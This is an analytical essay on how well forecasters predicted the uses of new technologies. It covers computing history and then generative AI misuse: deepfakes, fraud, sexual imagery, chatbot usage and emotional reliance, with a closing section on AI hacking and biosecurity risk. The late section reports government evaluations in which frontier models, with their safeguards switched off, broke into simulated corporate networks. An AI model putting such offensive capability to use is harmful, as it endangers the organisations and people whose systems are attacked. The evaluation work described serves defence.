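In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), he reports a test he ran with his colleague Glen Urban on software for designing circuit boards. They picked a trend, the packing of more components onto each board, and surveyed 136 users. A statistical sorting put 38 of them into a group that was ahead on the trend and less satisfied with existing software. Of these lead users, 87% had built their own design system, compared with 1% of the other 98. Experts from five leading firms then specified the best system they could, using only features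 that at least one of them had already built. The researchers showed other users a description of this system alongside three alternatives. Of the 71 who gave usable answers, 79% ranked it first and 5% preferred the best product on the market.

The gap between 87% and 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted people partly by whether they had built their own system. The final comparison is better evidence, but it was about improving software for a job the users already did, so it does not show that lead users can foresee a new kind of use.

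The history of computing has good examples of lead users. Dan Bricklin needed a spreadsheet for his own classes, and the ARPANET's researchers wanted to reach distant colleagues at any hour long before most people did. But Gordon Bell also fits much of the description. He built a system for a need that he expected everyone to have eventually, but the market never developed. Home computer owners in 1983 were early too, and 35% of them wrote programs, but most later owners never took up programming. Von Hippel's definition of a lead user requires that the need will become general, which nobody can check in advance.

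In *The Generative Internet* (2006), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls a technology generative if large numbers of people, acting without any common plan, can use it to produce things nobody asked for. He says this is more likely if the technology makes difficult jobs easier, adapts to many different jobs, takes little skill to master, and is cheap and legal to obtain. Paper has all four qualities, and a child can draw on it or fold it into a toy aeroplane. A real aeroplane saves a great deal of effort, but it does one job, takes long training to fly and is very expensive.

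In Zittrain's account, a company could study the market and write a new program for the personal computer, or people who needed the program could pay for it or write it themselves. He doubts that market research alone would have produced the spreadsheet, because it was so unlike an adding machine that firms might not have seen what else it could do. He cites an estimate that the world had about 18 million amateur programmers in 2004, three times the number of professionals. No forecaster could know what they were all trying to make. Some were writing viruses, which Kahn and Wiener's list had left out, and Zittrain points out that a computer that runs anyone's program also runs malicious ones.

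Zittrain's argument doesn't easily explain why closed systems have also produced surprises. The French state chose the Minitel terminal and ran the network, but people used it to chat. Apple decides which programs iPhone owners can install from its store, but outsiders have still found a huge number of uses for the phone. *Dr. Generative* (2010), a review of his later book, compares the Apple II with the iPhone to show where the argument is strong and where it is weak. Openness probably increases the number of uses that people try, but a closed system with millions of users can also surprise its owner.

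### Forecasters' own work

Forecasters often start from their own work. Howard Aiken built his machines to solve differential equations. According to Rosenberg, he said in 1956 that if the same design also suited a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". By then General Electric had been using a computer for its payroll for about two years.

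Companies do this too. Rosenberg notes that people in the 1830s and 1840s saw railways as feeders for canals, and that Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Guglielmo Marconi expected shipping lines, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages, while David Sarnoff, later the head of the radio company RCA, pictured music and news in every home. Time Warner expected interactive television to sell films, and Intel expected the new uses of parallel processing to run on Intel processors. Zittrain (2009), in *Law and Technology*, writes that established companies bet on closed networks such as CompuServe and AOL while the important new technologies came from "obscure backwaters".

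Forecasters have also underestimated how much people would use new systems to talk to each other. The ARPANET's planners played down mail, Minitel's planners did not expect chat, and the phone companies promoted web pages while their customers sent text messages. In Rosenberg's account, the telephone began as a business instrument for exchanging specific information, such as the terms of a contract. Planners had to justify their spending, and a machine that does calculations or sells films is easier to justify than one that lets people talk, which they can already do.

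A rule of always betting on contact between people would have failed in some cases. AT&T's whole business was contact, yet it lost heavily on the Picturephone. Meta owns the world's largest social networks and lost far more on its headsets, which were supposed to become places to meet. Contact also doesn't explain the spreadsheet, web search or the training of neural networks.

Forecasts that a machine will speed up something people already do are also often correct. NVIDIA's 2007 examples were all calculations its customers were already running, and nearly all lasted. Forecasters who extrapolate from existing activities are usually right about the uses they name but miss many others.

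Rosenberg picked most of his examples himself and calls them anecdotal. In a comment published with his paper, the economist Luc Soete asked whether historians write about certain technologies because their effects came as a surprise. The objection is fair and applies equally to ARPANET mail and Minitel. But it cannot explain the whole gap, because Wise and Karnofsky also found the gap in collections that nobody had picked for surprises.

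### Why a named use is a poor bet

Uses are hard to foresee partly because a use may need several complements, and the chance that all of them are ready in time can be low even when each one is likely to be. Suppose that a use needs four complements, and that each has a 70% chance of being ready by the date of the forecast. If each becomes ready independently of the others, the chance that all four are ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.

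A company that wants to sell the use has worse odds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in another comment on Rosenberg's paper, writes that a firm has to ask whether anyone can solve the problem, whether the firm itself can, whether it will be first, and whether the product will sell. If the use has a 24% chance and the firm has a 20% chance of being the one that profits from it, the firm's chance of profiting is about 5%. Time Warner had a very good list of uses for its Orlando network, but other companies made most of the money from them.

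Suppose a new capacity has 30 possible uses, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming important. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Someone who predicts only that some important use will emerge is therefore very likely to be right, but someone who names five of the 30 has a 59% chance of getting none right.

Capacity is easier to forecast than its uses because a capacity forecast can be right without naming the method. Capacity grows if any one of several methods works, whereas a use fails if any one of its complements is missing. Rosenberg describes how engineers got 24 or more conversations out of a pair of wires that had once carried one, and how fibre ruined the prospects of communication satellites in the 1980s. A forecaster who bet on cheaper long-distance capacity did well, even though satellites were a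 bad bet. When chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds, they added cores, and total processing power kept growing. Soete thought that chip design followed a fairly straightforward path, unlike the search for new drugs, which depends much more on trial and error.

These calculations assume independence, which is rarely true. As Rosenberg says, we know very little about how the uncertainties are related, even in hindsight. If one event can supply all four complements, the chance of the use rises from 24% towards 70%. The pandemic did something like this for remote medical consultations. If the complements compete for the same money, the chance can fall well below 24%.

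Correlation among the possible uses matters even more. Suppose all 30 need a fast line into the home, and the chance of getting one is 50%. With the line, each use has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each use still has a 10% chance overall, and on average three of the 30 succeed, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50%.

| How the 30 uses are related | Chance of each use | Chance that at least one succeeds |
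|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 96% |
| All depend on one line that has a 50% chance | 10% | 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

The forecast that something big will come is therefore safe only if the possible uses do not all depend on the same thing. Most respondents to the 2014 survey expected compelling new applications that would take advantage of much faster internet connections. Chatbots turned out to be very big, but they hardly needed the faster connections. On a strict reading, most respondents got even this broad forecast wrong, because they had tied it to one kind of capacity.

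### Whether anyone could list the uses

Some writers go further and argue that such forecasting is impossible in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, later used the example of the wheel, arguing that anyone who could predict its invention in enough detail would already have invented it.

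Popper's argument is sound, but it explains few of the misses, because most of the unforeseen uses needed no new knowledge. MIT had a mail command six years before anyone sent mail between computers on the ARPANET, accountants had long worked on ruled tables, and neural networks were decades older than graphics chips. Bitcoin mining is the best example in the history of computing of a use that did need new knowledge. NVIDIA published its list of uses in 2007, and the design for Bitcoin appeared in October 2008. Even that design was not wholly new, since programmers had proposed similar puzzles in the 1990s to limit junk mail.

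In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), the mathematicians Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil and the biologist Stuart Kauffman made a different argument, mainly about evolution. They argued that a physicist can describe every possible position of a set of billiard balls before working out where they will go, but a biologist can't list in advance everything that might evolve. For example, lungs in some fish held both air and water and evolved into swim bladders, which help a fish to float, and a worm or bacterium might then evolve to live only in swim bladders. Betting on dice is rational because the six outcomes are known, but in evolution "we do not even know what 'can' happen". They thought the same was true of economies.

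Kauffman (2013) argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* that no algorithm can list all the uses of a tool or, in general, find a new one. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. His reasons are that the number of uses is indefinite and that they have no natural order, unlike whole numbers. He also describes engineers who kept breaking the frame of their first tractor until one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the frame, though he admits this may be only a story.

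Kauffman's conclusion that uses cannot be listed does not follow from his two premises. Things without a natural order can still be listed in an arbitrary one, as words are in a dictionary. A computer could print every possible English sentence, starting with the shortest, and any use that a sentence can describe would eventually appear. Longo and colleagues could reply that a new function may need words that do not exist yet. But people can usually explain new words with old ones, and "a table that recalculates itself" would have made sense to an accountant in 1960. However, almost all of the printed sentences would be nonsense, and the computer would have no way to pick out the ones that described something useful. Kauffman's claim that no procedure reliably finds new uses is therefore better supported.

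Kauffman's argument is about listing every use, while forecasters need only the important ones. Renting out a fishing spear made from a screwdriver is a real use of a screwdriver, but nobody has to prepare for it. Thirty years ahead, Kahn and Wiener named more than half of the main home uses of computers in 1997. If Kauffman is right, no forecast can be sure of naming every use, but it can still name many of them.

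### What Licklider and Moore had in common

Licklider and Taylor in 1968 and Moore in 1965 named important uses years before the public had them. They did so by starting with things people already wanted, existing equipment in Moore's case and conversation, news and advice in Licklider and Taylor's. They could also see working examples in MIT's shared computer and the armed forces' integrated circuits.

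Moore's watch and the online communities lacked only a few complements, and the forecasters knew roughly what these were. The watch needed a display, and the communities needed many more terminals and a network, which Taylor's office was about to build. People also wanted the translating and dictating machines that Berkeley forecast, but nobody in 1949 knew how to write the programs for them.

Moore also looked for jobs that other methods did badly. The kitchen computer's job, storing recipes, was not one of them, because a box of cards does it well.

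They succeeded partly because they used broad terms such as "home computers", and Licklider and Taylor's date was wrong by decades. Any two successes chosen in hindsight will have something in common, and nobody has checked a complete list of forecasts to see whether those with these features come true more often.

Electronic mail would have passed all of these tests in 1967. Roberts thought of it but judged it unimportant. His mistake was in ranking the uses, and no list of possible uses would have corrected it.

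## Predicted and observed uses of generative AI, 2018 to 2026

Forecasters of generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound and video, ranked faked sexual images too low, as Roberts had ranked electronic mail too low. In February 2018, 26 researchers published the best-known early forecast of how people would abuse AI. They knew that people were already swapping faces into pornographic videos, but they treated this mainly as a warning about political misuse.

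### Nineteen scenarios from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Its forecast extends about five years ahead and covers only deliberate harm, not indirect effects such as mass unemployment. Of its 19 scenarios, eight are about digital security, five about physical attacks and six about politics.

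Much of their argument concerned how much time an attack takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generic scam email fools one reader in 10,000. An email tailored to its reader fools one in 20 but takes an hour to research and write. In a 40-hour week, a criminal can write 40 tailored emails and fool two people, or send a million generic ones and fool 100. If a model can tailor emails in seconds, the criminal can send 10,000 in the same week and fool 500.

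This prediction turned out to be right. In a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails that AI had researched and written, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate for generic emails was 12%.

Five of the 19 scenarios depend on generated text, sound or video.

| Scenario | By early 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
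| Messages tailored to each victim | Mostly experiments | Common |
| Chatbots that talk to victims of crime | Rare | Common in scams |
| Realistic videos of leaders saying things they never said | A few crude ones | Common, though many are openly fake |
| Disinformation tailored to individual voters | Almost none known | Little evidence outside experiments |
| Floods of generated text that bury real information | Just beginning | Common, but mostly to earn advertising money |

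Almost none of these uses were common within the five years, but most are now. The prediction in the last row was right about the use but wrong about the motive. It described deliberate attacks on public information, whereas most people who run websites full of machine-written news just want visitors to see the adverts.

The researchers warned that these were not definitive forecasts and that "other malicious uses will undoubtedly be invented that we do not currently foresee". Reddit and other sites were already removing sexual fakes when the researchers finished writing, but none of the 19 scenarios covers them. They appear only near the end of the chapter on politics, as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see.

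### OpenAI and GPT-2

A year later, OpenAI used a forecast of misuse to decide whether to publish GPT-2. The model, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, could continue any passage a user gave it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one.

The announcement listed four good uses for such systems: writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It also listed four malicious ones: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. All eight are now common. Speech recognition is the weakest of these predictions, because its biggest improvements came from training on recorded speech. Counting it as a miss gives a precision of seven out of eight, or 88%.

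OpenAI then tried what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions of the model one at a time and assessing the effects after each. In May 2019 it published a second, larger version and shared the two largest only with partners in AI and security. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics have treated this warning as a false alarm, and they were right about GPT-2 itself. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, the model produced a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted a fake news story could write a better one by hand. But OpenAI's list of malicious uses was about systems "like GPT-2", and in its six-month update the company expected the problems of large models to grow. Models good enough for all four uses reached the public in late 2022,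 less than four years after the announcement.

### Twenty crimes, ranked

In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop on how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years or so. News of GPT-2 broke during the workshop. The 31 participants came from universities, companies, the police, defence and other parts of government.

Working in small groups, they rated each crime on harm to victims, the criminal's gain, how feasible the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and placed them on a grid of 16 squares, with only one square at each extreme and four in the middle, which forced them to decide which crimes stood out. The organisers added feasibility to difficulty of stopping, added harm to gain, and used the smaller of the two sums as the score. A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both likely to succeed and serious.

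The table below sorts the 20 crimes by how much they concerned the participants. A crime counts as common if police, regulators or online platforms were dealing with it regularly by late 2026.

| Concern in 2019 | Common by late 2026 | Rare or unproven so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Faked voices and video, tailored phishing, AI-written fake news | Driverless vehicles as weapons, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail | 3 of 6 |
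| Medium | Fraudulent "AI" products, AI-assisted hacking, tricking face recognition | Criminals with military robots, corrupted training data, autonomous attack drones, shutting people out of online services, manipulating markets | 3 of 8 |
| Low | Gaming recommendation systems, fake reviews, forged art and music | Burglar robots, hiding evidence from police AI, AI-assisted stalking | 3 of 6 |

Nine of the 20 are common, a precision of 45%, and the forecast has years left to run. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, armies use drones that steer themselves to a target, but criminals rarely do. Criminals blackmail people with AI-made nude pictures, but the workshop had in mind software that searches huge collections of personal data for secrets. Counting this blackmail as a hit raises the precision to 50%.

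Low-ranked crimes became common as often as high-ranked ones. This doesn't count against the low ranking of fake reviews, which the participants thought easy but minor. Rating forgery the least worrying crime of all was a clearer mistake. They did so partly because AI could not produce a painting that would fool an auction house, but forgers turned to songs and e-books, which have no physical original to fake. By late 2025 the streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-made songs a day, and it judged most of their plays to be fraudulent.

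None of the four crimes that depend on robots, drones or driverless vehicles has become common. Without them, the precision is nine out of 16, or 56%.

By a reasonable count, generative AI has become important in eight kinds of crime: impersonation fraud, tailored phishing, AI-assisted hacking, fake news, fake reviews, forged creative work, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and sexual images of children. The workshop's participants named the first six, a recall of 75%. Sexual fakes could be counted leniently as faked video, but the participants' examples were frauds and videos of public figures behaving badly.

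They missed sexual images partly because they gave low ratings to crimes that target one person at a time, which seemed to offer no way to reach many victims. But a single app that removes the clothes from photographs can serve many offenders, so there can be many victims even if each offender targets only one.

### What the first count of deepfakes found

Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) was the first large count of faked videos online. Deeptrace, which sold detection software, found 14,678 of them, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Non-consensual pornography accounted for 96%. Every pornographic video showed a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The pornography sites carried advertising, which suggested that they made money.

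The count covered only what Deeptrace could find, mostly on English-language sites, and the number of videos is a poor measure of how much harm each one does. One convincing fake on the eve of an election could matter more than thousands of obscure ones. Public debate focused on that possibility before the American elections of 2020 and 2024. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk.

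### Election fakes in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked the fear against the 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* recorded in elections around the world that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that 39 were not meant to deceive anyone. Candidates used AI to translate speeches, and one with laryngitis typed messages for an AI copy of his voice to read aloud. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

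Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. A group that tracked misinformation about the American election found that people used ordinary tricks, such as slowing down a recording or cutting out a word, seven times as often as AI.

The most famous fake was a telephone message in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. A human impersonator could also have recorded the message. PolitiFact reported that the man who made the fake said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme on that scale.

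This is good evidence that fakes did not swamp the 2024 elections, but a list of known fakes leaves out any that nobody noticed. The cost comparison also considers one fake at a time, while AI's advantage is greatest for someone who wants thousands, in many languages. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted the result, which is to their credit as forecasters but gave them a stake in the answer.

One view is that misinformation is limited mainly by demand, since people accept false stories that suit what they already believe, and by the difficulty of getting anyone else to see those stories. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on interviews in India and Taiwan. Political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because a hidden fake could bring them legal trouble and damage their reputation. If these users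 are typical, the findings from 2024 may not apply to a foreign government or an anonymous group, which has less to lose.

### Fraud and sexual images

Forecasts of fraud were more accurate. In 2019 criminals copied the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them about €220,000. Fortune (2019) reported that the company's insurer published the story as a warning and that security experts expected more such cases. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. In 2025 the FBI's internet crime centre received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million. Those losses were only about 4% of the total reported to the centre, although many victims cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

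Sexual fakes spread much further once making them took no special skill. In 2019 most tools needed around 250 pictures of the victim, but later ones needed a single photograph. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X started asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in pictures other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

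Legislation addressed the predicted uses of deepfakes before the observed ones. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels. A label helps a voter who might believe a false video, but not a woman in a fake nude picture that everyone knows is fake. In 2026 legislators amended the Act to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-made sexual images of children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, seven years after Deeptrace's count.

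### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, it called the chatbot a research preview and asked users for feedback. Employees reportedly bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users in five days.

OpenAI had a better idea of how people would use ChatGPT than of how many would use it. The launch announcement showed sample conversations in which ChatGPT corrected a piece of code, explained a theorem and wrote a note to a new neighbour, and people went on to ask for all three kinds of help in large numbers. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the company's head, said that ChatGPT was great for "fun creative inspiration". He warned that relying on it for factual queries was not such a good idea, but users did so anyway.

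In September 2025 OpenAI and economists from Harvard and Duke published *How People Use ChatGPT*, the first large study of what people typed into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up about three-quarters of conversations, while coding and self-expression were niche uses. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that practical guidance accounted for about 29%, including about 10% for tutoring, and that looking for information had grown from 14% to 24%.

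OpenAI has continued the series, using an AI model to sort a million messages from adults by topic each month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) compares the first month with the latest.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
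| Pictures and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The users changed as well. People with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026, and the share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%.

Requests to ChatGPT for technical help, which includes programming, grew in number even as their share of messages fell. ChatGPT handled about 450 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. In the 2025 study, technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% over roughly the same year, so the number of these messages rose from about 54 million a day to about 130 million. Programmers also moved to specialised tools. The figures leave out company accounts and OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual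 data* (2026) acknowledges.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and argues that they are moving from asking it questions to having it do tasks. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished piece of work when they are at work as when they are not. This compares two settings, so it does not show a change over time. Among the individual accounts OpenAI measures, the share of messages about work has fallen by more than a third since 2024. The shift may well be happening in Codex and in company accounts, which these figures do not cover.

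Most forecasters also overlooked students' use of AI for homework. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within six weeks of its launch. Of British undergraduates surveyed in early 2025, 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, and about one in six had put AI-written text directly into it. Neither OpenAI's list of malicious uses for GPT-2 nor the London workshop's list of crimes included cheating at school, perhaps because the lists focused on criminals and propagandists, while most people who misuse chatbots are ordinary users taking short cuts.

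### Emotional reliance

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind looked at ordinary users too. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), published a year before ChatGPT, describes 21 risks. They include uses by criminals, such as cheaper disinformation, fraud and help with hacking, and unintended harms, such as false medical or legal advice, leaks of private information and lost income for artists. Another risk was that people would treat a fluent machine as human and rely on it too much.

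Much of the list has since come true. Courts have caught hundreds of lawyers citing cases that chatbots invented, and many authors and artists have sued AI developers. The list's broad wording made correct predictions easier, and it mixed established risks with ones that Weidinger and colleagues only anticipated. It also omits cheating at school, as earlier forecasts did. It is still the best early forecast of how language models would cause harm, probably mainly because it did not start by imagining an attacker.

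Brundage and colleagues had come close to the same idea when they wrote that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations. They were thinking of chatbots used for fraud, but people became attached to chatbots that weren't designed to defraud them.

Estimates of how often people use generative AI for companionship and emotional support depend on what one counts. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role-play. Earlier in 2025, the writer Marc Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but he drew largely on posts in online forums, where people tend to describe striking experiences rather than routine ones. The 1.9% may be somewhat too low, because requests for marriage advice could be classified as practical guidance, and the study left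 out users under 18.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that about as many had conversations suggesting they were planning or considering suicide.

It is less clear whether chatbots make people lonelier. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial that assigned 981 people different kinds of conversation and different voices. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and saw less of other people. But they chose how much time to spend, so their loneliness may have led to the heavier use instead of resulting from it.

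OpenAI foresaw emotional reliance on its models but underestimated it. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had a section on the subject, which mentioned a tester telling the model that this was their last day together. A year later the company replaced GPT-4o with a new model almost overnight. Many users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

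### Wrong, or only early

Some of the uses that forecasters named have not yet appeared. Attacks by robots and driverless vehicles still lack one requirement, cheap and capable machines that criminals can obtain. Such machines are improving, so the physical attacks forecast in 2018 and 2019 may yet happen. The misuse feared from GPT-2 required only a better model, which arrived within four years.

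The forecast of deceptive election videos is harder to excuse as merely early. In 2024, campaigns around the world had tools that were cheap, easy to use and good enough. Many used them openly, and the known deceptions did little that older methods could not. On that evidence, the forecast misjudged what campaigns wanted to do and would have been wrong even with a later date.

Persuasion tailored to individual voters may be a different case, because until recently no machine could argue with each voter separately. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect researchers had measured for political advertisements in earlier elections. Chatbots can therefore shift voters' views, but the participants were paid and had agreed to talk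 about politics with a machine. A campaign would have to find voters willing to do so without pay.

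## Forecasts of AI in cyberattack, biology and research

AI-assisted hacking depends on fewer other things being in place than AI persuasion does, because it doesn't require the victim's agreement, whereas a chatbot can only persuade voters who agree to talk to it. Developers and governments treat such hacking as one of the most dangerous uses of frontier AI, along with helping people make biological weapons. Some also worry that AI will speed up its own development faster than anyone can check the results.

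### Forecasts of AI-assisted hacking

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, which on the British intelligence scale means a probability of at least 95%. It thought AI would improve existing methods, especially researching targets and tricking people, much as Brundage and colleagues had argued in 2018. It did not expect new kinds of attack by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would help more states and criminals break into networks by 2027.

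The first forecast is hard to score because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. According to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the agency's incident team handled 430 incidents in 2024, up from 371 the year before. The next annual count was 429, but the number the agency classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. AI may not have caused that rise. The best-known British attack of 2025, on the retailer Marks & Spencer, began with impersonation, which doesn't require AI.

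The NCSC's 2024 annual review expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's senior technologists, argued the reverse in September 2026. Attackers can use an AI agent as soon as it works, but defenders first have to persuade an organisation to let the agent change systems that people depend on, and a mistake could bring those systems down. The 2024 forecast seems to have left out the need for this permission.

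### Capability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can finish alone, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the revised trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

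Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and its launch had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had relied on scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy to separate it from GPT-5.5.

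AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one, in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*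 (Shanklin, 2026).

The result probably overstates what a criminal could do with the public versions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult group. Even so, AISI has underestimated the speed of progress several times within about a year, although it has better access to the models than most forecasters.

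### Harm in 2026

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but was less sure that it was better at finding them. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

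Counts of security flaws mostly measure defenders' work, because people usually report a flaw so that someone can fix it. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI (reported by the French technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

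On these figures, the number of flaws that attackers use has roughly doubled even though the share has held steady, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws and 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. The count is a poor measure of damage, because one flaw in a common program can expose thousands of companies and another may expose only one.

Direct evidence of attacks is recent. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. These attacks could have increased without a matching rise in exploitation if existing attackers were switching to AI tools.

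Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC was therefore right in January 2024 about how people would use AI, but it reported its clearest evidence of a rise about ten months after its two-year forecast ended.

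### Biology

Experts on biological weapons made errors in both directions. The largest survey of their views is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for cases in which AI had gained some ability or governments and companies had taken precautions.

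| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The estimates in the second and third rows look reversed, because AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus should worry people more than AI that scored highly on a test. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of other abilities, but the figures are probably too rough to support fine comparisons.

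Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

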